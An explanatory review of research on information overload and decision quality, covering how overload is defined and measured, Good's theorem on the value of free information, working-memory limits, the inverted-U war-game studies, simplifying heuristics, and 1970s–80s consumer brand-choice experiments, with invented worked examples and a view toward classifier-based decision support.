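# Information overload and decision quality: the evidence, and how far it applies to decision support with classifiers

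## What information overload means and how studies measure it

Information overload is the idea that, beyond some point, giving people more information makes their decisions worse. Researchers have tested it for more than fifty years, mostly in marketing, accounting and management. If the idea is right, anyone who designs a report or a screen can help readers by leaving some information out.

Before seeing a new patient, an emergency doctor looks through the patient's electronic record for old diagnoses, current drugs and recent test results. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes and words in such records at one American health system. In 2006, when the system introduced electronic records, the median patient arrived with 5 earlier notes, totalling about 1,700 words. By 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one patient in five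 had a record longer than *Moby Dick*. Reading the median 2022 record at 250 words a minute would take almost four hours. A doctor who takes three new patients an hour has twenty minutes for each, which must also cover the examination, tests and treatment.

No doctor reads the whole record, so its size does not show whether it harms decisions. Patterson and colleagues measured records, not decisions, and they cite evidence that access to earlier records improves diagnosis. The doctor may find the one note that matters and ignore the other 358, miss that note, or lose time needed for the examination while searching. It is unclear whether the doctor would decide better with fifty notes. The same question arises when a hospital adds a score to the doctor's screen by installing a classifier, a program that assigns a case to a category such as "sepsis likely".

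People complained about having too much to read long before the term "information overload" appeared in the 1960s. Roetzel (2018), in *Information overload in the information age*, quotes a thirteenth-century complaint about "the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness of memory". Bertram Gross used the term in *The Managing of Organizations* in 1964, and Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* popularized it in 1970. Laboratory tests soon followed, and by 1974 marketing researchers were studying shoppers' choices among brands. Early initiatives to put more detail into companies' financial reports prompted accounting researchers to ask how this would affect readers. Hartmann and Weißenberger (2023), in *Information overload research in accounting*, a review of 57 papers, date the first accounting experiments to 1972–74.

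### Definitions

*The Influence of Task Interruption on Individual Decision Making* (Speier, Valacich and Vessey, 1999) gives the usual definition of information overload, with wording taken from Milford and Perry (1977). Overload occurs when the input to a system exceeds its processing capacity. In people, that capacity depends largely on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once. The definition is rather hard to apply because a person's capacity can't be measured directly. A researcher can add information until decisions get worse and then conclude that the person has passed the limit, but this reasoning is circular if the limit is meant to explain the decline and the decline is the only evidence for it.

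Schick, Gordon and Haka proposed in 1990 to count time instead. By their definition, people are overloaded when they need more time to process the information in front of them than they have. The time needed includes dealing with other people as well as reading and calculating alone. For the emergency doctor, a call to a specialist uses some of the same twenty minutes as reading the record. Both times are in minutes, so an observer could in principle measure them before the decision. Overload then depends on the situation as well as the record, so the same 359 notes might overload a doctor with twenty minutes but not a specialist with a free afternoon.

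In practice the two definitions are hard to distinguish. Speier and colleagues interrupted students in the middle of production-planning problems. An interruption takes time from the main problem and also pushes material out of working memory, so the student has to reread it. Interrupted students did worse on complex problems and better on simple ones. Either definition would predict the loss on complex problems.

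Roetzel found no widely used standard definition and combined both versions into one. It defines overload as a state in which a set of information keeps a person from working out the best possible decision because some resource is scarce. The scarce resource may be personal, such as short-term memory, or belong to the task, such as time or budget. The complexity, repetitions and contradictions of the information matter as well as its amount. In Roetzel's example of the two kinds of scarcity, an auditor may be able to read every expense voucher and still lose track of what they say, or there may be too many vouchers for the whole team to read. The experiments on time pressure that Roetzel discusses reproduce the first situation, in which the auditor can read everything. The emergency doctor is in the second, with more information than can be read.

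In *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, Eppler and Mengis (2003) collected seven definitions from management research. Some of these do not refer to decision quality. In one, overload begins when the amount of information people use in their decisions starts to fall, and in another, it begins when they judge that they have more than they can use efficiently. The first definition is a problem because people can use more information without making better decisions. Hartmann and Weißenberger point out that even the most elaborate processing cannot improve a decision if the added information is irrelevant or repeats what the person already had.

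A stricter usage defines overload only by its result. Information load is the amount of information a person is given for a decision, and information overload is a load at which further information makes the decision worse. A long record, a short shift and a harassed doctor are therefore reasons to suspect overload, but they do not establish it.

### What counts as more information

Researchers usually measure information load by counting options, which are the alternatives a person can choose, or cues, which are the individual pieces of information about a case or an option. The example of a bank officer deciding on business loans can illustrate the several ways experiments have increased load.

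| What grows | Example |
|---|---|
| Options | Twelve firms to compare instead of four |
| Cues per option | Eight financial ratios for each firm instead of four |
| Variety of cues | A profit figure beside the sales figures, instead of sales for one more year |
| Irrelevant cues | A figure that does not help to predict repayment |
| Redundant cues | A second ratio that rises and falls with one already on the page |
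| Fineness of detail | Monthly sales in place of the annual total |

Whether a cue is irrelevant depends on the question. An ankle fracture from ten years ago has little bearing on chest pain but may matter a good deal for a fall. Researchers judge relevance by testing statistically whether the cue helps to predict the outcome, or by asking experts. They judge redundancy by how closely two cues are correlated. In Iselin (1993), one of the accounting studies that Hartmann and Weißenberger review, a cue counted as redundant if its correlation with another was 0.85 or higher. A redundant cue can still be relevant, but it repeats what the reader already has, and the reader may have to read it to find that out.

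Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplicated text came from the writer's own notes and half from other people's. If the emergency department records are similar, the doctor's 58,662 words contain far fewer separate facts than their length suggests.

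Adding finer detail changes both the number of cues and what they reveal. An experimenter who replaces an annual total with twelve monthly figures gives readers more cues, but also shows them a seasonal pattern that the total concealed. Any difference between the two groups of readers could come from the quantity or from the pattern. A summary also does not always make the work easier. Chervany and Dickson (1974) condensed operating data into averages, ranges and similar statistics, and the people who received the uncondensed data decided faster.

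Two experiments can both double the amount of information but test different things, because one may add relevant cues and the other irrelevant ones. Most of the accounting experiments added relevant cues. A loss of accuracy in one of those would be a reason to limit how much relevant information people get, whereas a loss caused by irrelevant cues is only a reason to remove them.

### How studies judge a decision

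Researchers need a standard of decision quality to tell whether a decision got worse. The most convincing standard is the real outcome. In the most common accounting task, participants see figures from real firms and predict which ones went bankrupt, and the experimenter already knows which did. Outcomes depend partly on luck, since a firm with very poor figures may survive, so the measure needs many cases to be informative.

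Other studies set problems with a known best answer. Speier and colleagues gave students cost estimates for six possible warehouse sites and asked which to develop and how the sites ranked by cost. Researchers can mark the answers exactly, but such tasks are somewhat artificial, since the best decision for an emergency patient, for example, is not known in advance. Researchers must also decide how to score near misses. Roetzel defines performance as the probability of reaching the best possible decision, so a student who picks the second-cheapest site scores no better than one who picks the most expensive.

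Where no right answer exists, researchers may compare decisions with those of experts or a statistical model, or measure agreement and consistency instead. Agreement, which the accounting literature calls consensus, is the extent to which different people reach the same judgment from the same information. Ashton (1985) found that agreement correlated with accuracy in a prediction task, which gives some support for using it as a stand-in. Still, doctors can agree on a wrong diagnosis, especially if the same conspicuous note has misled them all. Consistency is the stability of one person's judgments, and several studies measure it by how well a simple formula reproduces them. High consistency doesn't imply good decisions, since a loan officer who refused every applicant would be perfectly consistent.

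Hartmann and Weißenberger describe one technical reason why studies use these weaker measures. Many researchers want to know which cues a person relied on, and they estimate this by regression, a statistical method that relates the person's judgments to the cues. For the estimate to work, the cues must not be correlated. In real firms they are, so experimenters invent firms, which have no real outcomes, such as bankruptcy, to check the judgments against. A fall in agreement or consistency under a heavy load is therefore weaker evidence of overload than a fall in accuracy, and it deserves less weight when the two disagree.

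Studies should record decision time separately from decision quality, because people who receive more cues usually take longer but may decide equally well. In an emergency department, the extra time may still delay care for the next patient.

### Feeling overloaded

Much recent work measures overload by asking people whether they feel overloaded, which is much easier than checking their decisions. A 2026 study of day-surgery patients, *Analysis of latent profiles and influencing factors of information overload*, asked patients to rate eight statements from 1 to 4 and counted a total of 23 or more out of 32 as high overload. In *When better data meets better design*, Merriweather, Lyytinen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 564 American physicians about their record systems and found that those who rated their system as easier to use reported less overload. The survey included no diagnoses that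 could be checked for accuracy. *GenAI literacy and perceived decision quality in e-commerce*, also from 2026, used shoppers' own opinions to measure even the quality of their decisions.

Such answers are informative about strain, which is worth knowing about in itself, but they are a poor substitute for measures of decision quality. The review *Dealing with information overload* mentions studies in which felt overload rose with the amount of information and others in which it fell. In an experiment by Hirsch and Volnhals (2012), summarised by Hartmann and Weißenberger, participants received too few cues to solve a problem, the best number, or more than that. Accuracy was highest with the best number. Felt overload rose between too few cues and the best number, where decisions improved, but did not rise significantly between the best number and too many, where decisions got worse. The improvement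 was partly built in, because people with too few cues could not have found the best answer, but anyone relying on the questionnaire would still have cut information where it was helping.

### Three possible results

Suppose loan officers judge 100 firms. With four financial ratios per firm they get 70 right, and with eight they get 76 right. If they get 78 right with twelve, the extra ratios still help, but less than before. If they stay at 76, the extra ratios take time to read without improving accuracy. If they drop to 72, the extra ratios reduce accuracy, and only this drop is overload in the strict sense.

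People often confuse these results and mistake a levelling-off for overload. The difference matters in practice because a useless cue can stay on the page if somebody else needs it, while a harmful one should be removed. Testing too few loads leads to the opposite mistake, which is missing overload that is there. In the example, 72 right with twelve ratios is still better than 70 with four, so a study that compared only those two loads would find that more information helped, and would miss the better result at eight. A small experiment can also easily overlook a modest gain or loss, so a finding of "no significant difference" should be read with care.

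The expected result depends partly on the kind of cue. Iselin (1996) drew three curves to show this. One shows only the benefit of relevant cues, which reduce uncertainty, and it rises and then levels off. Another also counts the effort of combining each relevant cue with the rest, so decision quality rises to a peak and then declines, a pattern known as the inverted U. The third is for irrelevant cues, which take effort to combine but don't reduce uncertainty, so quality falls from the first cue.

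The effect of redundant cues is less clear, because accounting experiments have produced conflicting results. Belkaoui (1984) found that they raised accuracy, Rakoto (2005) found that they lowered it, and Umanath and Vessey (1994) found no effect. Hartmann and Weißenberger tentatively suggest that the results differed because the tasks were designed differently. Belkaoui added more ratios to a fairly short list, while Rakoto added whole financial statements.

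## Theory: why extra information could make a decision worse

### Free information and the ideal decision maker

An ideal decision maker never expects to lose by looking at free information, because ignoring it is always possible. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a three-page note in 1967. So if extra information makes decisions worse on average, either the information was not free or the decision maker was not ideal.

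An invented example shows why it holds. Suppose a bank gains $10,000 on a business loan that is repaid and loses $30,000 on one that isn't, and that 80 of every 100 applicants repay. Lending to everyone earns an average of $2,000 per applicant, which is better than lending to no one. Suppose the loan officer also learns whether each firm's auditor has attached a warning to its accounts. Auditors attach one to 60% of the firms that will default and to 10% of the firms that will repay. Of 100 applicants, 20 then have a warning, and 12 of them will default. Lending to these 20 firms would lose an average of $14,000 each, so the officer turns them down. Lending to the other 80 earns an average of $6,000 each, or $4,800 per applicant across all 100. An officer who ignored the warnings would still earn $2,000 per applicant.

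The same argument works for any decision. Call the possible outcomes s, the possible actions a, and the value of an action given an outcome u(a, s). Without the cue, the best action is a₀, and its expected value is

V₀ = Σₛ p(s) u(a₀, s).

When the cue turns out to have the value x, the decision maker picks the action with the highest expected value given x. That action is at least as good as a₀, since a₀ is still available. Averaging over all the values the cue could take gives

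V₁ ≥ Σₓ p(x) Σₛ p(s | x) u(a₀, s) = Σₛ p(s) u(a₀, s) = V₀.

The first equality holds because an outcome's probability given the cue, averaged over the cue's possible values, equals its original probability. V₁ is strictly larger if at least one possible value of the cue would make a different action better, as the auditor's warning does. The guarantee covers only the average. Individual decisions can still turn out worse, as they did for the 8 of the 20 rejected firms that would have repaid.

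Good assumed that the decision maker is certain to draw the right conclusion from the cue. Neth drops this assumption in *Rational Aversion to Information* and argues that rationality can then require people to refuse free and relevant information. A loan officer who read the warnings backwards, and lent only to the firms that had one, would lose $2,800 per applicant. An officer who thought the chance of making this mistake was above about 37% would do better not to look at the warnings.

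Another exception concerns people who cannot put a single number on their uncertainty. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern represent such uncertainty by a set of probabilities and show that ignoring relevant information is sometimes the better policy. Suppose a fair coin and a bent coin are tossed, and nobody knows how often the bent one lands heads. The chance that the fair coin shows heads is 50%. If a friend then reports that both coins landed the same way, that chance becomes equal to the bent coin's chance of heads, which could be anything. A report that they landed differently also leaves the chance unknown. After either report, someone who goes by the worst case would refuse a bet on heads that was favourable at 50%. This exception depends on a particular way of handling unknown probabilities and is rather far from the problem of a doctor with a long record to read.

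Extra information can also make a decision worse in a more ordinary way, by delaying it. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, and Barry, a NASA engineer, worked on screens for the flight engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's thrusters. An engineer who saw a fault during an engine burn had to continue the burn, halt it or redirect fuel, and a late decision could destroy the engine. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, Horvitz and Barry (1995) therefore modelled the value of an action as depending on the delay before it, and used this model to choose what a display should show. The net value of an extra reading is the improvement it makes to the decision minus the loss from the time spent on it. A reading that does not change the action brings no improvement, so the time spent looking at it makes its net value negative.

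Extra information can hurt anyone other than the worst-case reasoner only because it takes time and effort to process or because people make errors in processing it. Any theory of overload must explain why people cannot avoid these problems by ignoring the excess.

### How much people can hold in mind

The usual explanation starts from the limits of working memory. George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* reviewed two kinds of experiment. In one, people heard single tones and identified each by its pitch. They rarely confused four tones but often confused five or more, and in effect could tell about six apart. In the other, people repeated back lists of digits, letters or words, and managed about seven items.

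Miller's list experiments asked people to repeat items, which involves no decision. Horvitz and Barry's summary of Miller, that people cannot consider more than five to nine distinct "chunks" of information simultaneously, is a common reading but goes beyond the experiments. The limit on tones also applied to tones that differed only in pitch. When tones differed in six respects, such as loudness and duration, listeners could distinguish about 150. A page of financial ratios is more like the tones that differed in several respects than those that differed only in pitch.

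A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one. Miller described a colleague who learned to recode zeros and ones into larger units and could then repeat 40 digits without error. Estimates of capacity therefore depend on how much the experimenter lets people group or rehearse the items. In one design that makes both difficult, people see coloured squares for a fraction of a second and then say whether one has changed. They do well with three or four squares and worse with more. Nelson Cowan, in *The Magical Mystery Four*, puts the underlying limit at three to five meaningful items for young adults. Distraction may lower it further. Horvitz and Barry cite a 1965 experiment as evidence that people in distracting surroundings can retain and reason about only two concepts.

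Deciding requires people to relate items to one another as well as remember them. Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). Their participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students used to reading graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, a bar graph might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. A third variable, such as whether the cake has icing, can change the size of that difference. Participants had to choose the words that correctly completed a description of the graph.

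Every variable had two values, so a three-way interaction took 8 bars and a four-way interaction took 16. Problems with more variables would therefore normally involve more reading too. To separate these effects, the researchers compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had 8 bars between them, and compared three-way and four-way problems in the same way. The amount of reading was then about the same, and only the number of variables people had to consider together differed. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on five-way interactions. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the experiment, adds that confidence fell too, and quotes participants who said "I kept losing information" and "I just lost track".

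The experiment is small, but its comparisons are careful, and its participants should have been better at the task than most people. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, another paper on the same theory, gives a similar limit: two related items for most two-year-olds, three for most five-year-olds and four for young adults.

### Why the limit is not a maximum number of cues

Halford's limit applies to variables that a person must consider together in a single step, and the researchers chose problems that people could not break into parts. People can avoid the limit in most decisions, so it does not mean that nobody should see more than four cues.

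The simplest way to handle many cues is to take them in turn. A loan officer with twelve ratios can give the firm a point for each good one and keep a running total. The officer has to keep in mind only the total and the current ratio, so the method would work equally well with fifty ratios. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, a paper on how to measure the difficulty of complex problems, objects to counting all the variables in a system because people who control a system usually adjust one input after another. The number of variables is therefore a poor measure of how much they must process at once. Written notes also help, because people don't have to hold intermediate results in memory.

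Chunking also reduces the load, but it hides some of the information. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which is a relation between distance and time. A driver who reads speed from a dial has one variable to consider instead of three, which is enough for staying under the limit. But the dial does not show how the speed would change if the same distance took longer. A classifier's score is also a chunk. With it, the doctor does not have to combine the test results, but the score does not show how they produced the number.

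The number of cues on a page can be a misleading guide to how hard they are to process. Iselin (1987), in *The Effects of Information Diversity on Decision Quality*, describes an investment table with five years, five cash flows and one interest rate, which makes eleven cues but only three kinds of information. A reader who has understood one cash flow knows what to do with the next, so eleven different kinds of figure should be harder to process than this table.

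The limit does apply where the meaning of one cue depends on several others. High debt may be harmless for a firm with steady sales, dangerous if sales are falling, and harmless again if the firm owns property it could sell. A running total handles this badly because it gives debt the same number of points in every case. The capacity evidence is therefore a good reason to expect errors with a few strongly interacting cues, but a much weaker reason to expect them with a long list of separate ones.

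### The war game behind the inverted U

The inverted U comes from a laboratory war game, not from memory experiments. In 1965 Siegfried Streufert and Harold Schroder selected people with very high or very low scores on tests of abstract thinking, grouped them with others who had similar scores, and had them make decisions about the invasion of an island. The experimenters varied the number of messages each group received. *Load Effects on the Use of Strategy in Motivated Personnel*, a later account by Streufert, describes loads of 2, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 25 messages per half hour, presented in random order.

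The measure was the number of "integrations". A group scored one when it made a decision as the basis for a later decision of a different kind, then carried out the later one. For example, capturing a harbour in order to land tanks there would count if the group then landed the tanks. Integrations rose with load up to ten messages per period, or one every three minutes, and then declined. Groups with high scores for abstract thinking produced more integrations than the others, but both types of group peaked at the same load. Streufert reports that the pattern was reliable across experiments in several countries.

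Schroder, Driver and Streufert built a general theory on this curve in 1967, and accounting researchers treated it as a prediction about decisions. Iselin points out that the theory concerned how people process information, and that Schroder and his colleagues had not measured decision quality. A group could carry out a long plan, such as capturing a harbour and then landing tanks, and still lose the war. A group that received a new message every 72 seconds may also have been sensible to make fewer long plans, because the next message could make them obsolete.

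Not all the other measures from the same research followed the curve. The number of different aspects of a situation that people distinguished levelled off at about ten messages instead of falling. People made more decisions as load rose, including more that were inappropriate to the task. The number of inappropriate decisions is a closer measure of decision quality than the number of integrations, but its rise is hard to interpret because people were also making more decisions overall.

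The figure of ten is also a rate at which messages arrived during a game, so it doesn't directly show how many ratios to print on a page that a loan officer can reread. Streufert's other task, a simple video game, produced no peak. Players collected squares while avoiding two, four, six or eight moving objects, and their planning got steadily worse as the number of objects rose. But each added object also made the game harder, so even a player with unlimited capacity might have scored lower.

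Iselin tested whether the theory applied to business profit. Twenty people with management experience and twenty students each ran a simulated firm over several weekly sessions, setting prices, advertising and staff numbers. Everyone received the same number of cues, always more than ten, but for half of them the cues covered more kinds of information. If the inverted U held for decision quality, that half should have taken longer and made less profit. Iselin's summary of the results reports longer decision times but no loss of profit. The experiment therefore doesn't support the theory, but it is only weak evidence against it, because a study of forty participants could have missed a moderate loss.

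### How irrelevant cues could lower accuracy

Iselin's three curves from 1996 better explain how load might affect accuracy, because they separate relevant from irrelevant cues. An irrelevant cue takes effort to process without reducing uncertainty, so by this account it can only lower decision quality.

The size of the loss depends on how well the reader can tell which cues are irrelevant. In an invented example, half of a set of firms are sound and half will fail. One useful cue averages +1 for sound firms and −1 for failing ones, and is normally distributed within each group with a standard deviation of 1. A judge who calls a firm sound whenever the cue is above zero is right 84% of the time, which is Φ(1), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

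Now add k irrelevant cues, which are pure random variation of the same size, and suppose the judge simply adds everything up. The irrelevant cues average zero, so the total still differs by the same amount between sound and failing firms, but the variance of the random part has grown from 1 to 1 + k. Accuracy becomes

Φ(1/√(1 + k)).

If the judge gives every cue equal weight, accuracy is 69% with 3 irrelevant cues and 60% with 15, which is not far above guessing. A judge who can identify the useful cue and ignore the rest stays at 84% however many irrelevant cues there are. If the judge gives each irrelevant cue a quarter of the weight of the useful one, accuracy falls to 82% with 3 irrelevant cues and 76% with 15.

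The judge in this example forgets nothing, has enough time and adds perfectly, and goes wrong only by giving weight to cues that deserve none. A computer that used equal weights would make the same mistakes, while a statistical model with well-fitted weights would largely avoid them. Gadenne and Iselin's *Properties of Accounting and Finance Information and Their Effects* (2000) reported a difference of this kind between bankers and models that predicted company failure. Additional cues made both more accurate by reducing uncertainty, but irrelevant cues limited the bankers' improvement and left them less accurate than the models. The bankers still gained on balance from the larger set of cues, so they missed some of the benefit but were not overloaded in the strict sense.

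### How relevant cues could lower accuracy

Harm from a relevant cue is harder to explain, because even a judge who weights all cues equally gains from another good one. For the extra cue to make the decision worse, the judge must make some further error in combining the cues, and that error must grow quickly enough as cues are added to outweigh the gain.

A second invented example shows how quickly. Suppose that each of n cues is equally useful and that any one of them alone would give 69% accuracy. If the judge added them without error, accuracy would be Φ(d) with d² = 0.25n, and would approach 100%. Suppose instead that the judge makes random errors in combining the cues, and that these errors grow faster than the signal, meaning the difference between the totals for sound and failing firms. One formula with this property is

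d² = 0.25n / (1 + n²/36).

Accuracy then peaks at six cues and declines, forming an inverted U. If the errors grow only as fast as the signal, n²/36 in the formula becomes n/6, and accuracy levels off at 89% without falling. The numbers in both formulas are arbitrary, and the formulas give equal accuracy at six cues so that they are easy to compare.

| Number of relevant cues | No errors in combining | Errors grow as fast as the signal | Errors grow faster than the signal |
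|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| 3 | 81% | 76% | 78% |
| 6 | 89% | 81% | 81% |
| 12 | 96% | 84% | 78% |
| 24 | 99% | 86% | 72% |

Limited capacity is therefore not enough to produce an inverted U. People could make more errors with every added cue and still decide better, as in the third column. None of the memory experiments measured how fast these errors grow in real decisions, so they don't show which column is more realistic.

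The last column also assumes that the judge keeps trying to use every cue. A judge who stopped after six would stay at 81% whether given 12 cues or 24.

### Using fewer cues and simpler rules

Many psychologists think that people do something like this. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson make the case in *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993). They break each way of deciding into small mental steps, such as reading a number, comparing two numbers or adding them. Weighing every cue for every option takes many steps. Choosing the option that is best on the most important cue takes far fewer, as does discarding every option that falls short on that cue and then moving on to the next cue.

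Payne and colleagues simulated these rules on a computer, using choices among gambles. The simple rules often did nearly as well as full weighing, with much less effort. Under a tight time limit, some did better, because full weighing ran out of time before it reached an answer. No rule was best for every choice. Going by the most important cue works well if that cue matters much more than the others, and poorly if they all matter about equally.

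People seem to change rules in roughly this way. Payne found in 1976 that people choosing between two apartments tended to compare them fully, while people choosing among six or twelve quickly eliminated some based on a few features. In later experiments with gambles, moderate time pressure made people work faster and look at somewhat less information, and severe pressure made them compare the gambles one feature at a time.

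Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, goes further and argues that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one. The best-known example, "take the best", predicts which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. It checks the cues from most to least reliable and decides on the first one that distinguishes the two. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared it with multiple regression, which weighs all the cues together, on 20 real data sets. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. Take the best was right 71% of the time and used an average of 2.4 cues, while regression was right 68% of the time and used 7.7.

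Regression had done better on the half of the data used for fitting, at 77% against 75%. It lost its lead on new cases because some of its weights reflected chance patterns in the first half. Extra cues can therefore reduce accuracy even for software, which is not limited by working memory. This is consistent with Good's result, because Good's ideal decision maker does not mistake chance patterns in a small sample for reliable ones. With enough cases for fitting, fewer of regression's weights would reflect chance patterns.

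The main weakness in applying this to people is that the program calculated from the data which cues were most reliable, and a person may not know. In the invented example where six is the best number of cues, a judge who uses six cues, three of them irrelevant, is right only 67% of the time, which is worse than using a single good cue. Whether people can screen out irrelevant cues therefore matters to both theories, and experimenters have tested it directly.

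Halford, too, expected people to simplify, but warned in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that an overloaded worker "may revert to a simplified version of the task" and so make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure or in unusual circumstances. Payne and Gigerenzer would agree that this can happen, for example if an unusual circumstance shows up in a cue that the worker normally skips. They disagree with the overload theory mainly about how often simplifying makes decisions worse.

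The two views lead to different predictions for a loan officer who receives more and more relevant ratios. If the officer tries to combine them all and the errors grow fast enough, accuracy should rise and then fall, and removing some relevant ratios should improve it. If the officer adapts, he or she should at some point stop using additional ratios, and accuracy should level off. Removing relevant ratios the officer ignores would then save some reading time but make little difference to the decision.

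An experiment that measures only accuracy can't fully separate these explanations, because accuracy could also fall if the officer used the same number of ratios but chose the wrong ones. In that case, the remedy would be to mark the important ratios or put them first, and the page wouldn't need to be shorter. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to record which cues people look at or rely on, as well as how often they are right.

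## Experiments on consumers choosing products

In the early 1970s, marketing researchers began testing whether people given more information ignore some of it or make worse choices. Consumer advocates and many policy makers believed that shoppers would benefit from more facts about products. If more facts led to worse choices instead, a rule requiring longer labels could harm the shoppers it was meant to protect.

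### The 1974 experiments

Jacoby, Speller and Kohn (1974), in *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, had people choose among brands of a product. They varied the number of brands and the amount of information per brand, with three levels of each, and tested all nine combinations.

Tastes differ, so the researchers worked out the best brand for each participant. They asked how much each feature mattered to that person and what the ideal product would be like, then calculated which available brand came closest. They counted a choice as correct if the participant picked that brand.

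Suppose, for example, that a shopper rates the importance of price as 3 and of scent as 1. Detergent A is one step from the shopper's ideal on price and three steps on scent, so its total distance is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. Detergent B is two steps away on price and one on scent, so its distance is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. A is closer to the ideal, so it is the best brand, and choosing B counts as a mistake. But people may not be good at stating what matters to them. If the true importance of price to this shopper is 1.5, the distances are 4.5 for A and 4 for B, and B was the right choice.

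With more information, participants felt more satisfied and less confused but made poorer choices. The same three researchers, with Kohn now publishing as Berning, ran a follow-up with 192 housewives, again varying the number of brands and the amount of information about each. Jacoby, Speller and Berning (1974) concluded only that the results "tend to confirm" a limit on how much information consumers can use effectively.

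If the finding about satisfaction is right, asking shoppers what they want is a problematic way to design labels, because they would ask for the longer label and then choose worse with it. But this assumes that the loss in quality is real, which critics questioned within months.

### Correcting for chance

The best-known reply was Russo's *More Information Is Better* (1974). The original experiments measured total load by multiplying the number of brands by the number of facts about each, so four brands with twelve facts each counted as the same load as twelve brands with four facts each. Russo looked at the two quantities separately and concluded that more information per brand had helped people choose. Adding brands did lower the share of correct choices, but it also made a lucky correct choice less likely.

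Suppose that 50% of shoppers pick the best of four brands and 35% pick the best of twelve. Raw accuracy is 15 percentage points lower with twelve brands, but skill, measured relative to chance, is higher. A shopper choosing at random would be right 25% of the time with four brands and 8.3% of the time with twelve, so the first group did twice as well as chance and the second more than four times as well.

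Dividing by the chance level, however, is a crude correction. Shoppers who always found the best of four brands would score only four times chance, less than the 4.2 times chance scored by the group that was right 35% of the time with twelve brands. A better method is to estimate how accuracy should change with the number of brands if the shopper's ability stays the same, which depends on how people make mistakes.

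One possibility is that shoppers either recognise the best brand or guess. To reach 50% with four brands, a third of them must recognise it, because a quarter of the remaining two thirds will guess correctly. If a third also recognise the best of twelve, accuracy should be 39%. Another possibility is that every shopper forms a slightly inaccurate impression of each brand and takes the one that seems best. If the errors are normally distributed and the other brands are all equally good, the probability of a correct choice among n brands is

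P = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the standard normal density, Φ(x) is the share of the distribution below x, and d is how much better the best brand is, measured in standard deviations of the error. A d of 0.84 gives 50% with four brands and only 26% with twelve.

| | 4 brands | 12 brands |
|---|---|---|
| Blind choice | 25% | 8% |
| Same ability, if shoppers recognise the best brand or guess | 50% | 39% |
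| Same ability, if shoppers have inaccurate impressions of every brand | 50% | 26% |
| Invented result | 50% | 35% |

The 35% result would be a small loss of ability on one account and a gain on the other. Russo's objection therefore shows that a fall in raw accuracy as brands are added isn't evidence of overload, but it doesn't prove that people became more skilful. The objection doesn't apply to the amount of information per brand, because the chance of a lucky guess is the same whether each label has two facts or six.

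Shoppers also lose less quality by choosing the second-best brand when the set is larger. If brand quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, a shopper who picks the second best of twelve brands gets an average quality of about 85, while one who picks the best of four gets an average of 80.

### How many attributes are too many

In 1982 Naresh Malhotra, a marketing researcher at Georgia Tech, tested heavier loads. People became overloaded when they had 10 or more options, or information on 15 or more attributes (features of the options). Different measures of choice quality gave similar results. Russo's objection applies to the threshold for options, because a random choice is right 10% of the time with 10 options and 4% of the time with 25. Adding attributes doesn't change those odds, so the threshold for attributes is the stronger evidence for overload in the strict sense. It is also a high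 threshold, since even five products with 15 attributes each make a table of 75 entries.

Malhotra was also one of the critics. In the same year he published another article on the controversy with Arun Jain and Stephen Lagakos, and in 1984 he wrote one alone. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) cites both among the articles that criticized the original idea of overload on methodological and empirical grounds. Malhotra still accepted that people can be overloaded if they try to process too much information in a limited time.

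Jacoby had also changed his position by then. In 1984 he concluded that consumers in most real situations will stop far short of overloading themselves. Experiments that give people a full table of information and ask for a decision can show whether overload is possible, but shoppers in a store decide for themselves when to stop reading. Jacoby's later view fits the adaptive theory of Payne and colleagues well. It depends on people having read the right facts by the time they stop, and the economists David Grether and Louis Wilde tested directly whether people can screen out the wrong ones.

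In 1987, Kevin Keller and Richard Staelin tried to separate the quantity of information from its quality. When a label lists the most important features first, each added feature lowers the average usefulness of the list, so a researcher who adds features may be testing worse information as well as more of it. Keller and Staelin found that decisions improved as average quality rose, and got worse as quantity rose while average quality stayed the same. They took this to mean that consumers could not shield themselves from too much readily available information.

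Meyer and Johnson (1989), in *Information Overload and the Nonrobustness of Linear Models*, replied that the same method could have produced similar results even if consumers could process unlimited information. The problem is that the method judges choices against a linear model, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the scores, so a strong point can always make up for a weak one. People don't always choose that way. A shopper with sensitive skin may refuse any detergent with a certain ingredient, however cheap, while the model counts the ingredient as one drawback among several and may rank a detergent containing it first.

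Suppose, as an invented example, that each feature on the label has a 5% chance of making the model's top brand differ from the shopper's. A shopper who never makes a mistake will then choose the model's top brand 81% of the time with 4 features (0.95⁴) and 54% of the time with 12 (0.95¹²). The researcher would see a large drop in decision quality caused entirely by the scoring. Meyer and Johnson's objection means that Keller and Staelin's data cannot show whether their participants coped well. The objection applies to any study that judges choices by a formula built from people's stated preferences, including the 1974 studies.

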